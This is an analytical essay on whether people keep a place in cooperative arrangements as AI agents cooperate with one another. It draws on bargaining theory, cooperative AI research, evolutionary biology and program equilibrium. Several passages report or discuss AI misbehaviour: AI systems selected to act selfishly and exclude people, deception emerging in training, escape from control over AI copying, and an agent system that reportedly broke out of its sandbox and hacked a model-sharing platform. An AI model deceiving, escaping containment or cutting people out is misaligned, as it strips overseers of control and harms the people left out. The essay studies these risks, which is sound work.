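# Human-machine cooperation and cooperation among machines: can people remain part of it?

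## What it means to be part of a cooperative arrangement

Cooperation means acting so that a group does better together than its members would apart, often by giving something up. Drivers let each other merge, firms ship goods before they are paid, and governments report disease outbreaks that will hurt their own tourism. For most of history, every party was a person or an organisation of people. AI agents are now joining them. These are AI systems, today usually language models with tools, that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) notes that chatbots already serve as negotiation counterparts, financial advisers and customer-service staff. If a buyer and a seller each use a chatbot to negotiate, the two chatbots can settle the deal between themselves.

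If AI systems come to cooperate mainly with each other, will people remain part of cooperative arrangements, and on what terms? A cooperative arrangement is a lasting pattern of cooperation with identifiable parties, contributions and shares of the gain. A person can lose her place in one without anyone intending to expel her, if the others find they can manage without her. This is easiest to see by starting with two parties and then adding a third.

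### What holds two parties together

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, which they took from earlier work by Dvorak and Fehrler on games between people:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 each | 0 for you, 37 for your partner |
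| **You defect** | 37 for you, 0 for your partner | 17 each |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting brings 37 rather than 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 17 each when they could have had 30. Any four payoffs in this order create the same dilemma, provided that steady cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would bring each player an average of 18.5 a round, well short of 30. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) sets out both conditions.

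Repetition changes the sums. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *d* of another, and that each player follows a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 30/(1 − *d*) in total. One who defects now gets 37 at once and 17 in every later round, which comes to 37 + 17*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when

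30 ≥ 37(1 − *d*) + 17*d*, which gives *d* ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

A player who cheats gains 7 in that round and loses 13 in each later round, so cooperation holds if the players expect, on average, slightly more than half a further round. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the chance of another round was 0.8, which gives an average of four further rounds. A player facing grim trigger could therefore expect a total of 150 from cooperating and 105 from cheating at the start.

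Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Anwar and Georgalos also give the threshold for a gentler family of rules, which look back only one round and sometimes forgive a defection. Those rules need a chance of at least 17/30, about 0.57. Even when a threshold is met, cooperation depends on what the players expect of each other. If each expects the other to defect forever, defecting is still the best reply.

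The threat works because the cheat has no other partner. A cheat who loses the partner's cooperation loses 13 a round only if no one else is offering 30. A player can shut another out and still cooperate with someone only if there are at least three players. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that adding a third player usually gives some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the player who remains.

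### Four checks

Whether a person is part of an arrangement comes down to four questions:

- Does she contribute something to what the group makes?
- Would the others lose by dropping her?
- Does she have a say in what the group does and how it divides the gain?
- Does she receive a share?

A person can contribute to a cooperative arrangement, have a say in it or receive a share of its proceeds without doing all three. A novelist whose books were used to train a language model contributed to the income from the model, whether or not she has any say in its use or receives any of that income. A resident who receives a dividend from a tax on AI firms has a share but may have contributed nothing. An employee who must approve each of an AI agent's purchases, and always does, has a formal say, but if her approval never changes anything, the firm could dismiss her and save her wages.

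Of the four questions, the one about loss probably matters most, because people's say in the arrangement and their share of its benefits often depend on whether the others would lose something without them. If the others need them, they can refuse to continue until they get a hearing and a decent share. Otherwise, they must rely on goodwill or on a law that binds the others.

Two quantities make that question exact. A party's *marginal contribution* is the amount by which the group's total gain falls if that party leaves. A party can do a lot of work and still have a small marginal contribution. For example, if a warehouse has two night guards but needs only one, each guard works a full shift but has a marginal contribution of zero. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it leaves. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a woman selling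 her house who has a fixed offer from another buyer. She can take that offer if the talks fail, so no sensible buyer will propose less.

### Two AI systems and one person

Imagine an AI system A that orders stock for a chain of shops, an AI system B that sells for a supplier, and a freight broker, H, who knows the local drivers. Each can work alone, or any of them can work together. In some convenient unit of profit, they make:

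| Who works together | Total gain |
|---|---|
| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 2 |
| H alone | 1 |
| A and H | 4 |
| B and H | 4 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A, B and H | 12 |

All three together make the most, so there is a case for keeping H. To work out what her share could be, game theorists look for divisions in the *core*, which Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, defines as those that no subgroup can beat by breaking away. A and B can make 10 without H, so between them they must get at least 10 of the 12. That leaves at most 2 for H, which is her marginal contribution. She will not accept less than 1, which she can make alone. Brandenburger and Stuart, in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, show that under certain conditions a company likewise can capture no more than the value it adds.

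Now let A and B get better at working with each other, while H's abilities and the total of 12 stay as they were.

| A and B make without H | H's marginal contribution | H's outside option | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | H joins, for something between 1 and 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | H gains nothing by joining |
| 11.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A and B do better without her |

In the bottom row, the group still makes 0.5 more with H than without her. But she must receive at least 1 to stay, so A and B are better off alone. H is pushed out because A and B have become better at working together, although she is no worse at her job. Adding something is therefore not enough for people to stay in; they have to add more than they could earn elsewhere.

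How much H gets, between 1 and 2, depends on the bargaining. Muthoo explains that the more patient side tends to get more, since someone desperate for a deal today will accept almost any terms. The outcome also depends on what each side earns during the talks. If A and B keep trading and making their 10, and H keeps making her 1, the two sides are bargaining over one extra unit. Equally patient bargainers would split it evenly, giving H 1.5.

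H would do better if A and B could collect their 10 only by walking away from her for good. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this kind of bargaining, and its results favoured the prediction that an outside option affects the deal only when a bargainer would actually leave to take it. An even split of the 12 would give A and B just 6 together, so they would leave. An offer of 10 is enough to keep them, and they can't use their alternative to get more, so H keeps the full 2. Software that can keep trading while a person makes up her mind looks more like the case that leaves her with 1.5.

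A fair division may not be stable. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) presents the Shapley value as a good answer to what each party ought to get. Under it, each party receives the average of their marginal contributions over all the orders in which the group could assemble. H adds 1 if she arrives first and 2 if she arrives second or last, an average of about 1.67, which is within her range. But if A and B can make 11 on their own, she adds only 1 when she arrives last, and her average drops to about 1.33. A and B would refuse to pay her that much, because it would leave them with 10.67, less than they can make without her.

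These calculations assume, as Serrano notes of the basic model, that outsiders cannot stop a group from earning what it is able to earn, but people sometimes can. If a law barred A and B from trading without H's consent, the two could make only what they make separately, a total of 4, unless H agreed. The most H could get would then rise from 2 to 8, so an enforceable say in an arrangement can be worth far more to people than what they contribute to it.

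A and B also do not need to want anything for themselves. Their gains go to the chain of shops and the supplier, and through them to owners, staff or customers. An AI agent that acts for a particular person or organisation is that party's *delegate*, and anyone with a good delegate in the arrangement takes part indirectly. H stands for the people who do not have one.

### The cooperative AI agenda

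The paper by Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, set out a research programme on such problems, called "cooperative AI". It led to a $15 million foundation to support the work, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a page about the paper from GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked. Dafoe and colleagues objected partly that AI researchers had concentrated on games like chess, go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. They counted citations to research on interacting agents and found that 10 to 15 per cent of those in machine-learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

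The programme covers people who cooperate using AI tools such as machine translation, a person cooperating with her own AI assistant, people who deal with each other through their assistants, and whole organisations. Dafoe and colleagues expected that when people deal with each other through assistants, cooperation would move "down" from the people to the machines as the machines improved. They thought that machines dealing with machines might communicate at higher bandwidth, follow the principles of rational choice more closely and develop languages that people find hard to interpret. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous cars also had trouble with human drivers who inch forward at junctions. These differences are one reason A and B might make 10 together when either makes only 4 with H.

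Dafoe and colleagues also separate two problems that are easily confused. Making an AI system do what its user wants is a "vertical" problem, between one person and her machine. Getting several parties with different aims to work together is a "horizontal" problem, and it is their programme's main concern. H's problem is horizontal, because A and B may serve the shops and the supplier perfectly and still drop her. Avoiding conflict among AI systems would not help her much either. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out an agenda for doing this between very advanced systems. The goal is clearly worthwhile, but the better A and B cooperate, the more they can gain without a third party.

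Dafoe and colleagues describe four capabilities that make cooperation possible. *Understanding* means taking into account how others will act and what they want. In one of their examples, a researcher would happily work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in, but she picks the wrong one because she doesn't know which the colleague prefers. *Communication* helps when both sides know what they want and need to agree on a plan. Suppose two hunters can bring down a stag only together. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, they will hunt the stag, because the speaker then has every reason to follow through.

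In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the payoffs and being able to talk are not enough, because talk binds nobody. The players also need *commitment*. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, so it does better by cooperating. *Institutions* are the rules and expectations around the players, from driving on one side of the road to courts that enforce contracts. Repetition can count as an institution because it links each round to the next, which changes the players' incentives.

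Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that such skills can do harm. People who cooperate well can exclude others or work against them. Criminals trust each other more when a hidden market has a reputation system, and bidders in an auction can collude at the seller's expense. Coercion draws on the same abilities. Someone who knows what a partner wants also knows where the partner is weak, and a player who can make a believable promise can usually make a believable threat. Cooperation and coercion are hard to separate even in the friendliest cases, since grim trigger uses a threat to keep both players at 30 a round.

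Their working hypothesis is nonetheless that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill leave the world better off overall. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and that harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them. They add that larger cooperative groups seem to have outcompeted smaller, parasitic ones, both in evolution and in human history.

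The argument is plausible for the total, but H can still end up worse off. When A and B go from making 10 by themselves to making 11.5, H goes back to making 1 alone. The combined gain of all three rises from 12 to 12.5, but H loses whatever she was getting above 1. The argument requires improvements to be "broadly distributed", and here only one pair improved. If the same advance had also raised what all three make together to 14, H could have asked for as much as 2.5, which is more than she could ask for at the start.

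## What evolution says about who gets included

Most living things that cooperate can't sign contracts as traders do, so biologists have had to explain why they cooperate at all. Helpers give something up, so they ought to leave fewer offspring than neighbours who accept help and give none. Biologists have found several conditions under which helping survives anyway, and these conditions also largely determine who belongs to a cooperating group. Researchers now disagree about what they imply for people and AI systems.

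### Why cooperation needs explaining

In the simplest model, a cooperator gives up *c* to provide someone else with a benefit *b*, and a defector gives up nothing. Suppose that *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, measured in reproductive success, and that 50 members of a population of 101 cooperate, with partners meeting at random. On average, each defector gets 1.5, while each cooperator gets 1.47 but gives up 1, which leaves 0.47. Defectors therefore multiply faster until no cooperators remain, and then everyone gets 0. If all 101 had cooperated, each would have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but here natural selection favors defection without anyone having to reason about it.

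People cooperate more intensely than other mammals and in far larger groups. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, note that human societies grew from small communities to vast states within about 12,000 years. They also stress how much people now depend on each other. European explorers lost in Australia, Panama or the Arctic found that a large brain was little help. People don't know by instinct how to make poisonous plants safe to eat, start a fire or find water, and they can seldom work it out alone. They rely on know-how that earlier generations built up and passed on. *Cooperation*, an open-access textbook chapter, adds that working together probably helped people survive on the African savannah and then spread across the globe.

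Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that intelligence and language make it easier to lie, cheat and steal, so by themselves they would have made cooperation harder to sustain. They therefore reject the idea that people began to cooperate because they were clever and could talk. They think an account of cooperation should instead explain how social life came to be arranged so that helping is often the smart move. If they are right, there is no reason to expect an AI system to become more cooperative simply because it becomes more capable.

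### Five ways helping can survive

Theorists have described five mechanisms that can allow cooperation to survive natural selection. Each has a threshold that the ratio of benefit to cost, *b*/*c*, must exceed. With *c* fixed at 1, the last two columns compare help whose benefit is well above its cost with help that barely covers its cost.

| Mechanism | *b*/*c* must exceed | If *b* = 3 | If *b* = 1.05 |
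|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | 1/relatedness | Relatedness above 1/3 | Relatedness above 0.95 |
| Direct reciprocity | 1/chance of meeting again | Chance above 1/3 | Chance above 0.95 |
| Indirect reciprocity | 1/chance of knowing a reputation | Chance above 1/3 | Chance above 0.95 |
| Network reciprocity | Number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours | One neighbour |
| Group selection | 1 + group size/number of groups | Groups of ten: more than 5 groups | Groups of ten: more than 200 groups |

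The thresholds come from simplified models, and applying them to software requires an equivalent of "offspring". The closest is how widely people or other systems copy, deploy or imitate a design.

Kin selection works because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Relatedness is the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. At *b* = 3, a gene for helping brothers can spread, but a gene for helping cousins can't. Two copies of the same AI model share everything, so their relatedness is 1, and helping can spread whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. This requires that helping a copy leads to more copies, which might happen if a company saw that its copies worked well together and ran more of them. Relatedness between a model and a person is about zero, so no benefit is large enough for helping to spread this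 way. A model that learned from human writing carries a good deal of human culture, but a person's survival doesn't by itself produce more copies of the model.

Direct reciprocity needs no relatives, only repeated meetings, which deter cheating here as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the partner uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and that the chance of another meeting is *w*. Steady cooperation then earns more than constant cheating when

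(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which gives *w* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough, or half a further meeting on average. Suppose that one player is an AI agent and the other is a person whose help is becoming less useful. For the agent, *c* is still 1, but *b*, the value of her help, has fallen from 3 to 1.05. The agent now does better by continuing only if the chance of another meeting is above 95%, an average of 20 further meetings. Once her help is worth 1 or less, the agent gains nothing by continuing, however likely they are to meet again. The agent then has a reason to stop, while she would happily carry on, since the agent may be as useful to her as ever.

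The threshold depends on the ratio of what the agent gives up to what it gets back, however, so it falls if helping her takes less. If the agent gives up only 0.1 and she gives back 0.3, a one-in-three chance is enough again. Advanced AI systems might gain little from people but also give up very little to help them. Two AI systems that trade every day would clear the threshold easily. An agent that a firm creates for one task and then deletes would not, unless the firm keeps a record of who owes what.

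Indirect reciprocity depends on reputation rather than on the same two parties meeting again. A helps B, C hears about it, and C later helps A. People learn reputations through gossip. AI agents could consult shared records of each other's conduct almost instantly, so they would very likely know a partner's reputation. They could look up people just as easily, through credit histories or customer reviews. The harder problem is whose opinion affects an agent's reputation. An agent that cheats a person is worse off for it only if its next partners find out and care. They will care if they are people themselves or work for people who care. In a market where agents mostly buy from other agents, there may be no record of how any of them treats people.

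In network reciprocity, each individual deals only with its neighbours, and cooperators survive by forming clusters in which they help each other. A cooperator bears a cost for every neighbour, so cooperation is harder to sustain when each individual has more neighbours. In a chain of agents where each passes work to the next, nobody has more than two neighbours, and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 is enough. An agent with a hundred neighbours in an open marketplace would need a ratio above 100. The same ratios apply whether a neighbour is a person or a program, but someone with no links to a cluster gets none of the help its members give each other.

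In group selection, defectors outbreed cooperators within any mixed group, but groups full of cooperators grow faster and split more often than groups full of defectors. Cooperation wins if there are many small groups. Competing firms that each run a team of AI agents, and that copy the methods of whichever team does best, would come fairly close to group selection. Such competition rewards teamwork among the agents, but it helps people only if teams that include them beat teams that don't, which again depends on people's marginal contribution.

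### Choosing partners, and doing without them

All five thresholds compare helping with not helping, but a helper can often help someone else instead. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit to help either a person who will give back 3 or another agent that will give back 4. It will probably meet either of them again, so both pass the test for direct reciprocity. But if the agent has time for only one, it will help the other agent and the person will be left out. Biologists call this *partner choice*, and it is the evolutionary counterpart of the outside option in bargaining theory. It does less harm where capacity is cheap, because an operator who can run a second copy of the agent for almost nothing can serve both partners, although chips and electricity set some limit.

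Switching partners also has drawbacks. In *Post-association barrier to host switching maintained despite strong selection*, Dinges, Lively and Bashey-Visser studied bacteria that live in partnership with a host. They conclude that the barriers to changing partners are stronger when losing the present partner is harmful and when few others could replace it. A broker whose knowledge of local drivers exists nowhere else has this protection. Agents that share formats and protocols have much less of it, so their ties with each other could also be loose.

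Partnerships between species break down often enough that biologists consider it a constant risk. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* explains that, in general, this happens because each partner gains by contributing as little as it can. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows another way a partnership can end. The researchers used two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One couldn't make the amino acid isoleucine, the other couldn't make methionine, and each supplied what the other lacked. The researchers grew 48 mixed populations in normal conditions, 48 in salty water and 48 with a toxic chemical, for about 80 generations.

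In normal conditions, both strains survived to the end. Under stress, the mixed populations collapsed, but 37 of the 48 in salt and 41 of the 48 with the chemical later recovered. In every population that recovered, only the strain that had needed isoleucine was left, and it had acquired mutations that let it make isoleucine by another route. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues found little sign that the survivors had adapted to the salt or the chemical itself. Bacteria that had never depended on a partner did not collapse, so the pair was fragile mostly because of the dependence.

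Bacteria are very different from companies and software, but the experiment shows that a partnership that lasts in good conditions may not last in bad ones. The surviving strain only had to find a substitute for what the other supplied, and did not have to cheat or attack it. If people and AI systems come to rely on each other, what happens to them will depend a good deal on which side can replace the other's contribution first.

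### Hendrycks's argument that people will be left out

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the mechanisms behind cooperation would tie AI systems to each other and exclude people. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA. Web browsers changed in much the same way, as developers copied the successful ones and users abandoned the rest. AI systems also differ from one another, and developers build new ones from old designs and data and copy the ones that sell.

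From there, Hendrycks argues that the AI systems that spread most will tend to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that increase their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they have any intentions. An AI system that takes over someone's job and leaves them unemployed often counts. He expects competition to push firms toward such systems, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and so will generally outperform it.

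He then goes through the mechanisms that might have protected people. People rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer in return, and we would have similarly little to offer AI systems far more capable than any human. Those systems could still gain from helping each other, with people "left out in the cold". Kin selection would make matters worse, since AI systems are much closer kin to each other than to people. He states the rule for kin selection backwards, since relatedness has to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, but his conclusion still holds because relatedness between people and AI systems is close to zero. He argues that group selection would favour groups made up only of AI systems over mixed ones unless people added something. He grants that diverse groups often decide better, and that AI systems might at first want people in the group for that reason.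 But a large enough gap in ability would remove that benefit, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its decisions.

Hendrycks argues that the idea that wiser AI systems would treat people well depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AI systems would act on them. He thinks any of the three could be true, but that it would be folly to bet the future on all of them being true.

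The kinship argument is weaker than it seems, because human strangers are hardly related either and they cooperate all the time. Hendrycks's case rests mostly on reciprocity, but he considers what people could offer AIs much more closely than what AIs would give up by helping them. If both fall at the same rate, the threshold for cooperation does not change. Adding partner choice strengthens his case, because he then only needs to show that other AI systems make better partners than people do.

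Social norms could also protect people. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that once a community expects a behaviour, reputation and punishment can sustain it even if it disadvantages the individual, and this holds for almost any such behaviour, whether or not anyone benefits. Their examples include food taboos and the binding of girls' feet. By the same logic, a norm of including people could survive after they stopped being useful, as long as those who broke it were punished or lost reputation. Hendrycks finds more hope in incentives, built-in constraints and institutions than in kinship or reciprocity.

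### Are AI systems bred or wild?

The first half of his argument has drawn the most criticism. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's three conditions but point out that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Breeders have nonetheless produced many meek, obedient breeds by stopping aggressive dogs from reproducing, and often killing them. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shifts from a broad sense of natural selection, which includes breeding, to a narrow one in which nobody does the choosing. Only selection in the narrow sense gives grounds to expect selfishness.

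Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they escape and choose their own mates. House cats are somewhere in between, since most of them pick their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Engineers also plan large changes in advance and borrow ideas from rival products, which makes the process even less like natural evolution.

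Boudry and Friederich add that domestication does not guarantee safety. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that if very capable AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without supervision, the danger to human societies would be grave.

This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will evolve a will to dominate, but it is less help to someone like H, the freight broker. The ordering system and the sales system that dropped her were fully domesticated, in that a chain of shops and a supplier chose them because they made money. Domestication produces the traits that breeders want, but it doesn't make breeders want to include third parties.

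It does show where some people's bargaining power lies, though. If success for an AI system means being copied and used, whoever decides what to copy can give or withhold something very valuable. While they keep that control, *b* cannot drop to 1.05 for them, however little work they do. This works like a law under which A and B could not trade without H's consent. The control protects only the people who have it, who at present are mostly developers and paying customers.

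*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in *PNAS* in April 2026, distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. The paper says that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved in Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra ran safely inside a closed environment, but Müller and colleagues worry that current methods, such as agents that rewrite their own code, are moving AI closer to ecosystem conditions.

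They think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Breeders selected for milk or fur, which had no effect on whether people could control the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control over reproduction will favour whatever gets around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any. The researchers conclude that human control over the copying of AI systems has to be centralised and complete.

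In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers the objections of Müller and colleagues. They objected that control is already scattered, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many different users then decide which versions spread. Boudry replies that this describes most of the history of farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs to suit themselves, and that such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will turn out selfish. Müller and colleagues also warned that some users will select for addictive or harmful behaviour. Boudry agrees, but says that the harm then comes from human aims, as it does with cigarettes. He answers the worry about intelligence by pointing to chess programs, which became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

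The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that can write and run code has ways to get around its operators. Boudry's reply about farming is better as a point about evolution, but it again offers little reassurance to people who do none of the breeding.

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a commentary by Boudry and a short reply from the three authors. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* recounts the exchange. The three argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour because nobody can follow what happens inside them. Boudry concedes the risk but notes that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes. The three also said that deception already emerges from training. Boudry calls this only the appearance of deception, because a language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

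That last claim seems to conflict with an earlier essay in which Boudry argued that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively and so select against deception. If so, a model's future depends partly on whether anyone catches it, and retraining would miss any deception that goes unnoticed. It would still take many generations for this to produce anything like an evolved drive, and Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has yet given a convincing reason to expect that.

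Commenters on Boudry's July essay pointed to an incident in which an agent system running OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape makes containment look less dependable than Boudry's comparison with domestic animals suggests, though for evolution to occur, the system would also have to copy itself, with variations, over many generations.

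Both sides agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems. They disagree about how close such selection is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems used against feral ones. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace people or at least dominate them. Even without a catastrophe, losing control over copying would affect people's place in cooperative arrangements, because those who now decide which systems spread would lose that power and have to rely on what else they could offer.

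Even if people lost control, selection would not necessarily be blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently capable AI systems might plan their own successors according to explicit criteria. The resulting systems need not be selfish, but whether they had any use for people would depend on criteria that people no longer set.

### Could people and AI become one unit?

So far people and AI systems have been separate parties that may or may not need each other, but some biologists have considered whether they could merge. Separate organisms have done so before. Two ancient microbes combined to form the first complex cell, and its single-celled descendants gave rise to many-celled animals and plants. Biologists call the result a new *evolutionary individual*, whose parts succeed or fail at reproducing together and on which natural selection acts as a whole.

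*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how people and AI might become a single evolutionary individual. If society required everyone to carry an AI device, and each child received one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, children would inherit a pairing of person and machine. Some pairings would do better than others, and over generations selection could make the two sides more dependent on each other. The requirement would act as a scaffold, an outside structure that makes separate things reproduce together until they do so unaided.

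Rainey illustrates scaffolding with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in colour. The green strain grew faster than the red one. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 of 60 mixed communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, an even mixture of the two, red survived. It survived because the experimenters kept selecting communities that included it, although it had become no better at competing. A rule that rewarded firms for keeping people in their arrangements would work similarly, at least while somebody enforced it. Rainey expects that continued selection would eventually make the two strains coexist without outside help, but the experiment did not show this.

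*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of a 2025 essay in which Rainey and Michael Hochberg extended the idea. They describe an AI system that never copies itself but operates throughout a whole society, giving advice, passing on information and learning from people as it shapes them. They argue that selection could in time act on people and AI as one unit.

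Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes by which people and AI could move towards becoming a single unit. In the first, AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and change the conditions in which people live and have children. Rainey places today's language models here. This could push people and AI towards becoming a unit, but the combination would not be one because it does not reproduce. In the second, AI systems that reproduce form partnerships with people, as some species do with each other. Conflicts of interest would be likely, and the partners would need ways to police each other or to switch partners. In the third, which is the route from 2023, children inherit AI systems from their parents. Rainey now considers this the clearest candidate. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even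 a combination of this kind would need further organisation before it counted as a single mind.

All of this is speculative, as Rainey says, but his example from business is closer to what exists today. Companies compete and vary, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions were all held in an AI system that its owners could copy to a new site, where it would recruit new staff. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that reproduced most reliably. Rainey thinks such companies would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the system.

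People would be part of such an arrangement, but on poor terms. Rainey compares their possible position with that of mitochondria, the parts of a complex cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria descend from one of the two microbes that merged, and the other gave rise to the nucleus, which took control. It would make no difference that people had created AI, because selection on the whole does not depend on where the parts came from. Most complex cells would die without mitochondria, yet mitochondria do not control what the cell does. They lost most of their genes long ago and can no longer live anywhere else, and a party that cannot leave has little bargaining power even if it is indispensable.

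## Ways to cooperate that software has and people lack

The mechanisms of cooperation that biologists describe work for bacteria and people as well as for software. Software also has other ways to cooperate, because anyone who holds a program can read it, run it and copy it exactly. Two programs can use these to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if they have never dealt with each other before and don't expect to again. A person can't use them directly, so she needs a substitute to take part.

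### Programs that read each other

A program can read another program's instructions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced a kind of game based on this. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses the move. For example, a player could submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect."

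If the second player submits the same program, both cooperate and get 30 each, under the payoffs in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. If the second player submits anything else, the first program defects and the second player gets at most 17. Neither player can gain by switching programs, and a set of programs with that property is called a *program equilibrium*.

This works only if the two texts match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. An extra space would do the same, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but programmers who work separately will hardly ever write the same one. Such a program always defects against a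 person, because a person has no text for it to match.

Visible code doesn't guarantee fair terms either. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, that minimum is 17. Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, so the first gets 18 and the second 32.8. The first player accepts this because any other program would lead to permanent defection and a payoff of 17.

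### Programs that prove or simulate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues set out to design programs that could recognise a cooperative partner however its code was written. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

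It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", the theorem says that it can also prove P. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By its own code, each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof about each of them, so if such a proof exists, both do cooperate.
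3. The system can prove step 2 just from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each search finds a proof, and both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, but Oesterheld told Filan that the mathematician Andrew Critch has shown the argument still works if both programs check all proofs up to a long enough length.

The outcome depends greatly on what the programs try to prove. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compare FairBot, which they call DupocBot, with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This second program, which sounds more trusting, is FairBot with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, and swapping the words in a valid proof gives another valid proof. Two of these trusting programs therefore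 find a proof of defection and defect against each other. If one of them meets FairBot, the same symmetry means that they must make opposite moves. Since FairBot can't be exploited, FairBot defects and gets 37, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result by computer, and it settled a question that earlier work had left open.

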